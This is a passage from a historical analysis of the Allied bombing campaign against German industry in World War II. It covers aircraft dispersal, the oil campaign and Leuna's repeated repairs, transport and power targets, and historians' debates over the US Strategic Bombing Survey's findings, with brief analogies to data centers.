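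Dispersed plants also needed 20 percent more workers to handle the extra transport, inspection and planning, according to an estimate by Karl Frydag, who headed the industry's airframe committee. Every new workshop needed jigs and tools, and toolmakers were already busy replacing what bombs had destroyed. Focke-Wulf alone spent an estimated three million hours of labor on this work.

The most serious drawback of dispersal was that it made production depend on transport. Parts that had once crossed a factory yard now traveled between towns by rail, sometimes for hundreds of miles. This worked until Allied bombing disrupted the railways in the autumn of 1944. The workshops could still make parts, but final assembly plants could not get them. Dispersal had made transport links, rather than buildings, the industry's weak point. Computing spread over many sites would depend on network links in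 a similar way.

The Survey found no conclusive evidence that poor workmanship reduced aircraft performance by more than 5 to 10 percent, and improvements in design roughly made up for any such loss. Small faults were common, though. Göring complained that parts from different workshops did not fit properly and that even landing-gear wheels did not always match.

Spare parts were a more serious problem. Saur wanted the highest possible count of new aircraft, so he had the assembly lines use parts that would otherwise have gone to repair units. In calculating the industry's output, the Survey allowed for spares equal to 25 percent of airframe weight in 1941 and 1942 but only 15 percent in 1944. A wing sent to an airfield might have returned a damaged fighter to service with much less work than building a new aircraft, but Saur's production figures counted only new aircraft.

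### How many aircraft the bombing prevented

The Survey's aircraft specialists estimated that bombing kept Germany from building about 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, a period in which reported production was 53,000. They attributed about half the loss to the destruction of plants and half to dispersal and the inefficiency that followed. They also thought the loss would have been at least as large without dispersal.

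They calculated the total by subtracting actual production from planned production, which works only if the industry could have met its plans. Frydag assured them that it could have done so without the bombing, but he had helped to run the industry and had good reason to blame its failures on the enemy. The specialists themselves described the programs of July, September and December 1944 as "fantasy". Production fell furthest behind schedule after that summer, when the targets were least realistic and the railways were failing.

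The October 1943 program is a better yardstick because the specialists considered its rate of increase the realistic maximum. It called for 1,679 single-engine fighters in January 1944 and 3,327 in July. The industry made 1,315 and 2,627, about a fifth below the plan in both months. The estimate of 18,000 implies a loss of about a quarter over the whole period. The Survey was therefore probably not far wrong about the first half of 1944, but its figures for the last months of the year deserve less trust. Even the loss of a fifth is best read as an upper limit, since factors other than bombing might also have kept the industry from meeting such an ambitious program.

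Later research also suggests that the recovery was less sudden than it had seemed. In *Demystifying the German "armament miracle" during World War II* (2005), Budrass, Scherner and Streb used the annual audits of seven firms that represented about half of German aircraft producers. They argue that the important changes came before the war, when the government moved to fixed-price contracts in 1937 and decided in 1938 to concentrate production on a few types. Output then grew steadily, at first because workers became faster with practice and later because the firms had more labor and equipment. Their later article, *Fixed-price contracts, learning, and outsourcing* (2009), also finds much more continuous growth than the standard index of German arms production suggests.

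The Survey's annual totals fit this account. The number of aircraft built rose by 64 percent in 1943 and by 56 percent in 1944, so the year of the Fighter Staff was not exceptional. Monthly output shows a sharper rise because it fell from 2,337 aircraft in July 1943 to 2,015 in January 1944 before reaching 4,007 in July 1944. Part of that rise was growth that bombing and dispersal had held back over the winter. The attacks delayed the industry's expansion by some months but did not stop it.

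### Why the air force failed while output rose

An air force can use a fighter only if it also has a trained pilot, fuel, spare parts and an airfield. The scarcest of these limits how many fighters it can fly, and producing more of anything else does not help. Germany increased its supply of aircraft while it was running out of pilots.

American escort fighters were the main reason. The long-range P-51 Mustang arrived in December 1943, and the older P-47 had gained range by then. Once the escorts had orders to hunt German fighters, the defenders had to choose on each deep raid between letting the bombers wreck the factories and attacking them, which meant facing the escorts. They attacked and, according to Tooze, lost a third of their fighters and a fifth of their fighter crews in February 1944, more than half their fighters in March, 43 percent in April and about half in each of May and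 June. Between January and May, the number of German fighter pilots killed or disabled equaled the air force's entire complement.

Germany could replace lost aircraft within weeks, but replacing an experienced pilot took far longer. It had already cut pilot training before the fuel shortage of 1944 reduced it further. One senior American officer thought that, apart from the limited range of the German fighters, the Americans would still have won in individual combat if the two sides had exchanged aircraft. If he was right, even a better fighter would not have made up for Germany's lack of experienced pilots.

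A simple formula shows how losses can absorb an increase in production:

**F = P / L**

A fighter force settles at a size equal to the number of new fighters it receives each month divided by the fraction it loses each month. With 1,000 new fighters a month and losses of 10 percent, the force settles at 10,000. With 2,000 a month and losses of 50 percent, it settles at 4,000. If production doubles while monthly losses rise from a third to a half, roughly as happened in Germany in 1944, the force grows by only a third.

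The actual force does not seem to have grown even that much. Frydag repeatedly asked why the industry was making such efforts when the number of aircraft in operation appeared to stay the same. Fighter acceptances peaked at 3,375 in September 1944, yet only a minority of the new aircraft appeared in combat. The Survey could not establish what happened to the rest. It suggested that some were lost on the way to their bases or destroyed on the ground, that others lacked fuel or pilots, and that German officials may have inflated the production figures. German generals told the Survey that they had only 80 operational aircraft to oppose the Normandy landings on June 6, 1944. According to Tooze, the German air force in the west flew 275 sorties that day and the Allies flew 14,000.

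Bombing the factories contributed to this defeat. It held fighter production below plan in the months before the invasion and destroyed hundreds of aircraft standing at the plants. The Survey's aircraft specialists defended the choice of airframe plants for this reason, though they thought the attacks had failed to cripple the industry.

The air battles mattered more than the damage to the factories. By the spring of 1944 the German fighter force was no longer an effective opponent, although the factories were sending it more aircraft each month. The escorts could have fought the same battles over any target the Germans felt obliged to defend, as they had Schweinfurt. Attacks on aircraft plants drew German fighters into battle partly because the German air force needed the planes. An attack on a data center might use up some of the defender's air-defense missiles, but it would be unlikely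 to draw a large part of its forces into a losing battle, so it would have to weaken them mainly through the loss of computing.

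## Oil plants and the effect of repeated attack

In May 1944, with the German fighter force already losing control of the air, American bombers turned to the plants that made gasoline from coal. These synthetic oil plants had averaged 316,000 tons of fuel a month. According to the US Strategic Bombing Survey, they produced 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. Their output of aviation gasoline fell from 175,000 tons in April to 30,000 in July and 5,000 in September. By August the German air force was grounding aircraft to save fuel.

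### Why oil was different

Germany had little crude oil but plenty of coal. Its hydrogenation plants combined coal with hydrogen under high pressure to make gasoline good enough for aircraft. Other plants used the Fischer-Tropsch process, which yielded mainly diesel fuel and lubricants. *The Combined Bomber Offensive's Destruction of Germany's Refined-Fuels Industry* (Parramore, 2012) puts Germany's expected output for 1944 at about 7 million tons. Hydrogenation was to supply 3.8 million tons, crude oil 2 million, benzol (a coal by-product) 0.7 million and the Fischer-Tropsch plants 0.5 million.

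More than half the supply therefore depended on one type of plant, and Germany had few of them. The Survey counted 13 synthetic plants as the main source of aviation gasoline, plus three that had only started up in 1944. The plants were also hard to disperse. Workers could assemble aircraft wings in a textile mill, but a hydrogenation plant needed its gas generators, compressors and high-pressure vessels connected in a continuous chain. The largest, at Leuna in central Germany, covered 757 acres and used up to 180,000 gallons of water a minute.

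Germany started the war with an oil reserve of 1.9 million tons, only about three months' consumption, according to *BDA* (Ehlers, 2005), a dissertation on how the Allies assessed bomb damage. The reserve shrank that autumn and never again exceeded 1.5 million tons. Aviation fuel stocks, however, were at their highest of the war in May 1944, according to *The Oil Objective of Bomber Command*, a page on the squadron history site 429sqn.ca. The air force had saved much of that fuel by cutting pilot training, which left it with less experienced pilots.

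Even this stock would not last long. Ehlers gives 107,000 tons of aviation fuel held by the high command and another 207,000 tons in a reserve under Hitler's control, together equal to about two months of deliveries at the May rate of 150,000 tons a month. In June deliveries fell to 52,000 tons, 98,000 below the May level. Dividing the stock by that shortfall, as with ball bearings, suggests it would have lasted a little over three months, until early September. Speer warned Hitler on June 30 that aviation fuel would run out by September if the heavy attacks continued. The calculation treats May deliveries as the air force's monthly need and ignores fuel already at airfields, so its close match with Speer's warning is partly luck. The air force flew less and stretched the reserve until about November.

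Substitute fuels helped the army more than the air force, because trucks could run on gasoline mixed with benzol and alcohol, while piston-engined fighters needed high-grade gasoline. The army also converted some vehicles to other fuels.

Losing fuel also affected forces already in the field much more directly than losing bearings or airframes did. If a tank factory is destroyed, a tank division still has its tanks, but it cannot move them without fuel.

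### The first attacks

General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American strategic bombers in Europe, wanted to attack oil before the invasion of France. Eisenhower, the supreme commander, preferred to bomb railways to keep the Germans from rushing reinforcements to the beaches. Spaatz argued that German fighters, which were mostly ignoring the railway raids, would have to defend the oil plants. Eisenhower allowed him two days of good weather to test this. According to Parramore, 649 bombers attacked five synthetic oil plants on May 12 and 410 attacked seven on May 28, and the German fighters came up in force.

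Speer wrote to Hitler on May 30 that systematic raids had begun at "the most dangerous point". His only hope was that the Allied air staff understood economic targets as poorly as the German air staff did and would switch to other targets after a few attacks. The Allies had done that after Schweinfurt. This time they began a sustained campaign in June, once the invasion forces were ashore.

### Leuna, attack by attack

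Leuna had smoke screens, decoy plants and, by late summer, 500 to 600 anti-aircraft guns. On May 12 the bombers dropped 490 tons of bombs, and 95 tons exploded inside the plant. The explosions broke steam pipes, water mains and power cables in more than 250 places, and output fell from 96 percent of normal to zero. Several thousand workers had the plant partly running again in about ten days.

The second raid, on May 28, stopped production until June 3, but by early July the plant had recovered to about 75 percent of capacity. A raid on July 7 shut it for two days, and output then rose to 53 percent by July 19. Another raid on July 20 shut it for three days, and output recovered to 35 percent by July 27.

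On July 28 and 29 the Allies dropped almost 3,000 tons of bombs on Leuna, and three times as much exploded inside the plant as on May 12. Leuna produced nothing for eleven weeks, while five more raids interrupted the repairs. It restarted on October 14 and reached 28 percent by November 20, helped by bad bombing weather. Of the 1,324 tons dropped on November 2, one ton landed inside the plant. Six more heavy attacks followed in November and December, but the workers got output back to 15 percent in January. According to the Survey's summary, output stayed there until nearly the end of the war, but the more detailed log kept by its oil specialists records a raid on January 14 that stopped production again for at least two weeks.

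In all, the Allies attacked Leuna 22 times, flew 6,552 bomber sorties and dropped 18,328 tons of bombs. From the first attack to the end of the war, output averaged 9 percent of capacity.

*The How and Why Air Attacks Crippled the German Oil-Chemical Industry* (2012) reprints the oil specialists' findings, which include estimates of how long the plant would have needed to recover after each raid. The table gives some of these estimates.

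| Attack | Tons dropped | Tons exploding in the plant | Output just before, % of normal | Estimated time to regain about 70% of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28, 1944 | 133 | 41 | 8 | 22 days |
| July 7 | 93 | 31 | 76 | Under 14 days |
| July 20 | 361 | 87 | 53 | 14 days |
| July 28–29 | 2,945 | 291 | 35 | 4 to 5 months |
| August 24 | 450 | 75 | 0 | 6 months |
| January 14, 1945 | 2,413 | 260 | 15 | 9 months |
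| April 4–5 | 1,113 | 61 | 20 | About 10 months |

The early raids mainly broke pipes and cables, which workers could mend with materials at hand. The later ones also damaged boilers, compressors and gas equipment, and hit a plant that was still under repair. Even so, the specialists concluded that bombing had stopped production mostly by using up working hours, since it destroyed little essential equipment. They thought Leuna could have returned to 70 percent of capacity in "a few months" after the last attack, which seems inconsistent with the ten months in their own log.

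The synthetic rubber plant at Hüls, in the Ruhr, is a useful comparison because it suffered one accurate raid with almost no follow-up. On June 22, 1943, 89 tons of bombs exploded inside the plant, nearly as much as at Leuna on May 12, 1944. Hüls closed for a month and took six or seven months to return to full production. It escaped further serious damage, and American troops found it practically intact in 1945.

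### The interval between attacks

A simplified model shows why the timing of attacks mattered so much. Suppose each attack stops a plant completely for r days. Output then rises in a straight line and would reach full capacity after another m days, but a new attack comes every T days. As long as T − r is no more than m, average output as a share of capacity is:

**A = (T − r)² / (2mT)**

The plant runs for T − r days in each cycle, and its output climbs from zero to (T − r)/m. Average output while it runs is half that peak. Multiplying that average by the share of time the plant runs, (T − r)/T, gives the formula.

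The next table assumes that a plant is idle for 10 days after each attack and needs 60 more days to recover fully. These values are illustrative, not measurements from Leuna.

| Days between attacks | Output just before the next attack | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8% | 1% |
| 30 | 33% | 11% |
| 60 | 83% | 35% |
| 90 | 100% | 56% |

In the last row, the plant reaches full capacity after 70 days, so the formula no longer applies and the remaining 20 days at full output must be added. The 60 days of recovery yield as much as 30 full days, so the plant produces 50 days' worth of output in 90 days.

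Doubling the interval between raids from 30 to 60 days more than triples average output, because most of a plant's production comes late in its recovery. So one raid that misses because of cloud gives the defender much more than a few extra days of production. With the same repair times, a plant left alone for the 133 days between the second and third American raids on Schweinfurt would have averaged 70 percent of capacity.

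The model fits Leuna only loosely. The plant was attacked twenty-two times in eleven months, or about once every 16 days, which in the model would hold output to about 2 percent. Actual output was higher because several raids missed, the attacks came in clusters with long gaps between them, and early repairs were much faster than in the model. Later repairs took much longer. Leuna restarted two days after the raid of July 7, but took eleven weeks to restart after the raids of late July. Every attack in the model leaves the same amount of repair work, but at Leuna damage accumulated faster than workers could clear it.

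### Repair crews and photo interpreters

On May 30, Hitler put Edmund Geilenberg, a senior munitions official, in charge of repairing the oil plants and gave him priority for men and materials. Geilenberg inspected damaged plants himself and took skilled workers from locomotive and tank factories. He had 150,000 people working on repairs by September 1. By late autumn, the program had 350,000 workers, many of them forced laborers, on repair, dispersal and new underground plants. The underground plants were still unfinished when the war ended, partly because Geilenberg had used their equipment to repair the surface plants.

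Parramore reports that his crews could restore a plant to full production in six to eight weeks at most, but that the bombers usually put it out of action again within two or three weeks. The Survey quotes a saying attributed to the repair workers, "Today we have finished rebuilding the plants and tomorrow the bombers will come again." Speer said after the war that plants typically produced the equivalent of 10 to 14 days' normal output between attacks. His estimate may describe the better periods, since Leuna's average was much lower.

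The Allies timed their repeat attacks by watching the repairs. Earlier raids on oil had been episodic, according to Maxwell Air Force Base's *WWII Allied 'Oil Plan' devastates German POL production*. From May 1944 planners followed the rebuilding in aerial photographs and scheduled another attack when a plant was close to full production. Ehlers describes this work in Britain, where Peter Kent, a young oil geologist, led a small team of photo interpreters. The team kept a board showing the state of each plant, when to photograph it next and when it was likely to restart. A committee of oil experts used the team's reports to draw up a new target list every week. The Allies could check the reports against decrypted German messages, which sometimes listed the damage at a particular refinery or contained orders for units to save fuel.

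The analysts still overestimated the damage at first, as they had at Schweinfurt. In early June they judged that the May 12 raid had put Leuna out of action for at least a month, although the plant had restarted in about ten days. Regular photographs let them correct such mistakes. By late August the committee was advising commanders to attack important plants again without waiting for proof that they had restarted.

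None of this would have helped without many more bombers. The RAF dropped 16,000 tons of bombs in all of 1940 and 676,000 tons in 1944. Leuna alone received about 50 percent more than the 12,000 tons that the Survey counted for all the raids on Schweinfurt. The Allies could keep returning to a plant even when most of their bombs missed, as about 90 percent did at Leuna.

The weather worsened in October, and crews had to aim by radar through cloud. They usually missed and brought back few useful photographs. By the middle of the month the committee was unsure whether eight of the synthetic plants were working. The RAF's larger bombs did more damage to oil plants, but it dropped only 6 percent of its October bomb tonnage on them. By Parramore's figures, German output of all refined fuels rose from 281,000 tons in September to 337,000 in November before falling again in December. Four months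 of poor weather slowed the collapse, though output never came close to its spring level.

### Grounded aircraft and stranded tanks

The air force first saved fuel by cutting training. On July 10 it stopped training bomber crews except to replace losses and halved flying hours for student pilots. Late in the war some pilots went into combat with only 40 to 45 hours in the air. Factories cut the running-in of new engines from two hours to half an hour. By mid-August the air fleet covering France allowed only fighters to fly, and only for air defense. Dispersal had preserved the aircraft industry, but in January 1945 Germany practically stopped making aircraft other than jets because it lacked the gasoline for them.

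The effect on the army took longer and is harder to separate from other causes. Parramore cites a captured German battalion commander who complained to interrogators on June 16, only five weeks into the oil campaign, that the infantry in France had no fuel for its vehicles. Ehlers attributes most of the shortages in Normandy before August to wrecked railways, which kept existing fuel from reaching the front. From August on, there was too little fuel to send. On August 2, bombers also destroyed two large depots and two-thirds of the strategic fuel reserve in France. Field Marshal von Kluge blamed a lack of fuel when he asked on August 16 to withdraw from the pocket near Falaise, and the retreating armies abandoned thousands of vehicles.

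Tank production held up well by comparison, reaching its wartime peak of 1,854 tanks and related vehicles in December 1944, according to the Survey. That month Germany launched its last major offensive in the west without enough fuel to sustain it. The plan relied on capturing Allied stocks, and when that failed, many armored units ran out of fuel and were lost. In early 1945 the Germans massed 1,200 tanks against a Soviet bridgehead at Baranov on the Vistula, but lack of gasoline immobilized them and the Soviets overran them. The loss of war potential had made these forces in being useless, even though they were already equipped and at the front.

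### Explosives and rubber

The oil campaign also damaged industries that the Allies had barely aimed at. The gases used to make synthetic fuel were also used to make ammonia, which supplied nitrogen for explosives and fertilizer, and methanol, which was another ingredient of high explosives. The Leuna plant made fuel, ammonia and methanol, and accounted for about a third of Germany's synthetic nitrogen. German nitrogen output fell from about 75,000 tons a month in early 1944 to about 20,000 at the end of the year.

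Farming absorbed the loss of nitrogen at first. It had received 54 percent of the supply for the 1943–44 crop year. The government planned to cut this to 25 percent for the following year, then canceled the allocation altogether. Olson described this kind of substitution. By the end of 1944 there was almost no nitrogen left to take from farms, and explosives production fell sharply. Factories began adding rock salt to shells to stretch the explosive. Anti-aircraft crews were ordered to fire only when aircraft were attacking the site they protected and the crews were sure of a hit.

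Synthetic rubber production fell to 2,000 tons a month, about a sixth of its wartime peak. The largest rubber plant, at Schkopau, shut down because it depended on hydrogen from Leuna. Hüls, which had recovered fully from the raid of 1943, lost most of its gas when bombers hit the oil plants that supplied it. The damage spread from one industry to another, much as the industrial web theory had predicted. Even so, the Survey found no sign that the rubber shortage had limited the German army before the war ended.

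### Ploesti and the Soviet advance

The refineries around Ploesti, in Romania, were Germany's main foreign source of fuel. American bombers first attacked them in force in August 1943, flying low and taking heavy losses. The attack cut refining capacity from 9.2 million to 5.3 million tons a year, according to Ehlers' figures. But the Romanians had more capacity than they needed. They wrote off two refineries, repaired others and moved crude oil between sites through a new ring pipeline. Fuel deliveries to Germany increased until April 1944.

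The second campaign lasted from April to August 1944. At first Spaatz had no permission to attack the refineries, so he ordered raids on the nearby rail yards, knowing that many bombs would hit the refineries too. The bombers flew some 6,000 sorties and dropped about 13,500 tons of bombs. Ehlers estimates the bombing reduced productive capacity by 89 percent. Allied aircraft also mined the Danube, sinking more than 200 barges, and Speer later said the mines had done more harm than the attacks on the refineries. Soviet troops took the area in late August.

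Some historians give the Soviet army most of the credit for Germany's fuel shortage. Robert Pape argued in *Bombing to Win* that the loss of the Romanian and later the Hungarian oil fields crippled the industry. John Mosier has criticized the Survey for leaving out the Romanian loss. Parramore, a doctrine specialist for the US Air Force, replies that bombing had stopped production at Ploesti before the Soviets arrived, and that they captured the Hungarian fields only a month before Germany surrendered.

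The timing supports Parramore's account. Allied analysts estimated that the output of finished oil products available to Germany, including Romania's, fell from 1.36 million tons in March 1944 to 674,000 in July. After Romania changed sides, they expected at most 539,000. By these figures, more than four-fifths of the decline came before the Soviet capture. These are wartime estimates, but German records show the same early collapse in aviation gasoline, which came mainly from the synthetic plants. Romania and Hungary together had supplied only about a quarter of Germany's liquid fuel in 1943, so Germany could have lost both countries and still had most of its fuel if the Allies had never bombed the synthetic plants.

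The Soviet contribution was larger on the Eastern Front. *German Oil Production* records that Bütefisch, a Leuna executive who coordinated fuel production, told interrogators that most Romanian and Hungarian fuel went straight to the forces in the east. The refineries had recovered from bombing once, but after the occupation Germany would not benefit if they recovered again. Fighting on three fronts also raised consumption just as production fell. By July Germany was using more than twice as much gasoline and diesel as it made. Bombing caused most of the loss of supply, but the Allied and Soviet armies hastened the shortage and were there to exploit it.

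## What the Survey concluded and where historians disagree

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in September 1945 that Allied air power had been "decisive in the war in Western Europe". It credited air power with defeating the German air force, helping to beat the U-boats, making the invasion possible and bringing the German economy close to collapse. This verdict covers fighters and ground-support aircraft as well as heavy bombers, so it is about more than the bombing of industry. The Survey qualified its finding on industry by noting that Allied troops overran the German front lines before the full effects of the economic collapse reached them. It thought the German armies would otherwise have had to stop fighting effectively within a few months.

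The Survey also found that no single attack had put an indispensable industry out of action permanently. Truck production came closest. Three plants made most of Germany's trucks. One raid in August 1944 knocked out Opel's plant at Brandenburg for good, and attacks over the next two months eliminated the Daimler-Benz plant. The Allies never bombed Ford's plant at Cologne, but its production slowed because they had hit its suppliers and power source. By December, truck output was about 35 percent of its average for the first half of the year.

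### Estimating the lost output

German arms output roughly tripled between early 1941 and the summer of 1944. It might have grown faster without bombing, so the increase does not show that bombing failed. To measure the output lost to bombing, investigators had to estimate what an unbombed Germany would have produced.

Harrison and Voth (2025), in *War of attrition*, explain how the Survey did this for area raids on cities. It studied ten cities and estimated how many months of output each had lost, directly or indirectly. The losses came to 2.71 percent of a year's production for the whole country, from 39,900 tons of bombs. The Survey then applied the same rate of loss to area bombing everywhere in Germany:

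**L = 0.068 × B**

L is the percentage of a year's output lost, and B is the weight of bombs dropped on cities, in thousands of tons. The Survey's estimate of a 17 percent loss in 1944 therefore corresponds to about 250,000 tons. The method assumes that every ton does the same damage, whether it falls on an intact district or on ruins. It also includes all production, so a lost wardrobe counts as much as a lost gun of the same value.

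The British Bombing Survey Unit, a smaller counterpart to the American Survey, compared 21 heavily bombed towns with 14 that had largely escaped bombing. It measured the change in each group's output between April 1943 and June 1944 to cancel out growth common to both. Output rose in both groups, but the bombed towns ended up 13.7 percent short of the others. Their war production fell short by only 6 percent, and that gap narrowed over time as officials became better at shifting the losses onto civilian industry.

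The table gives the losses that each team attributed to area raids, as a percentage of what Germany could otherwise have produced.

| Period | American estimate, all production | British estimate, all industry | British estimate, war industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 1943, first half | 9.0 for the year | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 1943, second half | | 10.5 | 6.9 |
| 1944, first half | 17.0 for the year | 5.7 | 2.4 |
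| 1944, second half | | 9.0 | 2.6 |
| January–April 1945 | 6.5 | 12.2 | 3.7 |

The two teams' estimates for 1944 differ by more than a factor of two. The British method has its own weakness, because it assumes that bombing did not affect the unbombed towns. The comparison understates the loss if those towns ran short of parts from bombed towns, and overstates it if they took over bombed towns' orders. The last two British figures for war industry are largely guesswork, since they assume that Germany could still protect arms production as well as it had in early 1944. None of these estimates covers attacks on oil, railways or individual factories.

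The British team also estimated the quarterly capacity of every German war plant and compared the total with actual output. Arms production first fell below capacity in the spring of 1943. From then until June 1944 the Allies dropped an average of 81,000 tons of bombs a quarter on economic targets, and output fell short by 16 points on an index that stood at 100 in early 1942. Over the next nine months the tonnage rose to 285,000 a quarter, about three and a half times as much, and the shortfall rose to 123 points, nearly eight times as much.

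Harrison and Voth attribute this jump to exhausted civilian reserves. German consumers had absorbed the earlier losses by going without, and by mid-1944 the government could not or dared not take much more from them. This is plausible, but by then the Allies had also shifted more of their bombing to transport and oil, and Germany was retreating on every front. The British figures allow for factories in lost territory, but they probably can't fully account for the ore, workers and suppliers lost with it.

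### Railways, canals and coal

The Survey called the attack on transport "the decisive blow that completely disorganized the German economy". Germany entered the war with more track and railway yards than it needed. Barges carried another 21 to 26 percent of its freight, but trucks carried less than 3 percent, so they could not take over if both the railways and the waterways failed. The railways had made no important preparations for air attack.

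Bombing did not seriously disrupt German rail traffic until September 1944. The Allies had concentrated on French railways and extended the attack into Germany as the front approached the border. Weekly freight car loadings fell from about 900,000 in mid-August to 700,000 in late October, 550,000 just before Christmas and 214,000 at the beginning of March 1945. The waterways failed sooner. On September 23 bombers cut the two canals that linked the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, with the north coast and central Germany. In October a bomb set off a German demolition charge on a bridge at Cologne, which blocked the Rhine and stopped coal barges from reaching southern Germany.

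Shipments of manufactured parts were disrupted first because they traveled in mixed trains, which crews had to break up and reassemble in marshalling yards, and the yards were a main target. Coal traffic held up better, but when it declined the railways themselves ran short of fuel. The Ruhr loaded 21,400 coal cars a day at the start of 1944, about 12,000 after the September raids, and 9,000 in January 1945. The railways confiscated coal in transit for their locomotives, but their stocks still shrank from 18 days' supply in October to four and a half in February. By March, locomotives in parts of southern Germany stood idle for lack of coal, so the railways could move even less of it.

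Stocks in the factories delayed the effect. Total output held up fairly well through November and then fell sharply in nearly every industry. The army had priority on the railways and could still move its units, though it no longer knew when they would arrive. Couriers traveled with shipments of tanks so they could get off when a train stopped and report where it was. The Survey thought the railways in the west probably could not have supported another offensive after the Ardennes offensive in December.

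The historian Alfred Mierzejewski made the fullest case that the transport campaign caused the final collapse, in *The Collapse of the German War Economy, 1944-1945*. German industry ran on coal from a few mining regions, and the railways and canals carried it to plants all over the country. Cutting those routes stopped factories that had not been bombed. Mierzejewski's argument draws attention to the connections between places, whereas the prewar industrial web theory had looked for a product that every industry needed.

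The British unit's railway figures support him. The unit divided Germany into 31 railway districts, 23 of which the Allies had bombed heavily. Those 23 accounted for the whole decline in loadings in 1944, and the other eight showed no loss. Arms production fell one or two months after rail traffic did. The unit's head, Solly Zuckerman, was not neutral, since he had pressed for the transport campaign during the war, but the district comparison depends little on his judgment. The delay between the two declines counts against the objection that traffic fell only because factories had less to ship.

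The effects of bombing transport are harder to separate from the other things that went wrong in those months. Monthly steel production in Germany and the occupied countries fell from 2.57 million metric tons in July 1944 to 1 million in December, and lost territory accounts for about a third of that drop. The Survey blamed most of the damage to steelmaking on broken transport and interrupted supplies of electricity, gas and water, which heavy raids on Ruhr cities had also caused. Transport also received far more bombs than oil, with 32.1 percent of total tonnage compared with 9.3 percent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The USSBS’ Eye on Europe* (2011). Mierzejewski's case for transport as the main cause of the economic collapse is strong, but it doesn't show that transport was the most efficient target.

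### Electric power, the target the Allies passed over

The first American air plan put electricity at the top of its target list. The Allies never attacked the German power system systematically, partly because they believed Germany could switch power between regions through its grid. The Survey found that this belief was wrong. Germany had been short of power since the start of the war, and secret minutes recorded officials' fear that the Allies would discover how vulnerable the system was.

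According to the Survey, destroying the five largest power stations would have removed 8 percent of generating capacity, destroying the 45 largest almost 40 percent, and destroying the 95 largest more than half. Power stations were relatively easy to damage and slow to repair, and unlike bearings and fuel, electricity could not be stockpiled. The Survey concluded that an early campaign against power stations would have seriously affected war production.

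This is the Survey's most important counterfactual claim. Phillip Meilinger, a retired US Air Force officer, goes further in his Air & Space Forces Magazine article and says that a relatively small tonnage would have had catastrophic effects. The Survey's own figures are a reason for caution. To cut capacity by two-fifths, bombers would have had to disable 45 sites and keep them disabled, and disabling 13 synthetic fuel plants had taken months of repeated attacks. German repair crews had also surprised the Allies in every other industry. Still, the Survey's general reasoning seems sound. German officials worried far more about attacks on industries that served all the others, such as power, transport, oil, chemicals and steel, than about attacks on factories making finished weapons.

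### Galbraith, Tooze and the Ruhr in 1943

John Kenneth Galbraith, who directed the Survey's work on overall economic effects, was much more critical of the bombing than the Survey's summary report was. In Outlook India he called the bombing of German industry, transport and cities "gravely disappointing". He dismissed the attacks on bearing and aircraft plants as useless and thought the bombing of cities had no appreciable effect on war production. According to *Strategic Bombing Survey (Europe)*, an online account, he fought to stop others from rewriting the Survey's report to hide its main points. The account also repeats an argument that raids on city centers may have helped the arms industry, because waiters and bank clerks who lost their jobs went to work in factories on the outskirts.

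Some people probably did change jobs in this way, but the British comparison of towns counts against any overall gain, because war production fell behind in the bombed towns. Galbraith's skepticism fits the period before mid-1944 reasonably well but is much harder to reconcile with the transport campaign.

His view rested partly on the finding that Germany had not fully mobilized its economy until late in the war, which left it plenty of slack. Harrison and Voth agree that considerable slack remained until 1944, but their figures show that German civilian consumption had already fallen substantially. Real German consumer spending in 1943 was 19 percent below its 1939 level, compared with 24 percent below in Britain.

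Adam Tooze thinks the Survey and its successors underestimated the RAF's campaign of March to July 1943, which concentrated on the cities of the Ruhr. He argues that these raids stopped the growth of German arms production. HistoryNet, summarizing his evidence, reports a steel shortfall of 400,000 tons a month and a crisis in the supply of steel parts that spread through German industry. WW2Today's *Bomber Command* adds that Germany had to greatly reduce ammunition production.

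The Survey had found only a modest effect from the same raids. Steel production in the Ruhr fell by about 10 percent, and air-raid alerts reduced output more than bomb damage did. The two accounts are compatible if Tooze's shortfall is measured against the higher output German planners expected. Once planners have allocated steel to thousands of factories, their plan can fail even when the mills produce nearly as much as before.

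The timing supports Tooze's argument. The British estimates also show arms production falling below its potential in the spring of 1943, and *The Wages of Destruction* finds no sustained growth in output between July 1943 and February 1944. But the stagnation lasted for months after the RAF ended its campaign against the Ruhr. By then Germany was also coping with the destruction of Hamburg, the first American raids on aircraft plants and the relocation of factories, so the Ruhr raids can explain only part of the stagnation.

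Tooze also criticizes the RAF for turning next to Hamburg and, that autumn, to Berlin. It had lost 640 bombers over the Ruhr and, like the Americans at Schweinfurt, did not keep attacking to exploit the result. Even during the Ruhr campaign, HistoryNet reports, no more than half of British raids targeted the region.

### Resources diverted to air defense

Some historians give more weight to the resources Germany diverted to air defense than to what the bombing destroyed. According to EUCMH, German officials told interrogators that anti-aircraft weapons made up about 30 percent of all guns produced in 1944, and anti-aircraft shells about 20 percent of heavier ammunition. Speer put the share of arms, heavy ammunition, optical equipment and electronics that went to air defense at one-fifth to one-half. These weapons stayed in Germany while its armies were losing ground in Russia, Italy and France.

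Labor is harder to count. Speer thought that 1 to 1.5 million people worked on air-raid precautions and bomb repair in 1944. Meilinger cites 2.5 million for clearing debris, repair and dispersal, plus a million replacing destroyed civilian goods and another million making anti-aircraft guns. His broader categories explain some of the difference. He also states that air defense absorbed a third of the German war economy by June 1944, but does not explain the calculation.

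Richard Overy found that when German bombers attacked British cities in 1940 and 1941, electricity use fell by 10 to 25 percent and in nearly all cases returned to normal within ten days. Coventry, the worst case, took six weeks. Yet by 1941 Britain had 700,000 people working full time in civil defense and emergency services, and another 1.5 million part time. The defense was a far greater burden on Britain than the lost production. Overy found a similar hidden burden in Germany, where dispersed factories lost the advantages of being near their suppliers and skilled workers. Harrison and Voth add that Germany relocated 4,100 factories in the year to November 1944, using more than 70 percent of its available construction materials.

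Phillips O'Brien takes this reasoning furthest in *How the War Was Won* (2015). He argues that historians pay too much attention to equipment destroyed in battle and too little to equipment that never reached the front, either because bombing prevented its production or because it was lost on the way. More than half of the 93,000 military aircraft Germany built after 1941 were fighters, and from 1942 it kept more of its fighters in the west and over Germany than on the Eastern Front. O'Brien also cites German estimates that dispersal alone reduced the potential supply of Messerschmitt fighters by up to half between the summer of 1943 and early 1944. Germany spent as large a share of its resources on the V-weapons, which it built partly to retaliate for the bombing, as the United States spent on the atomic bomb.

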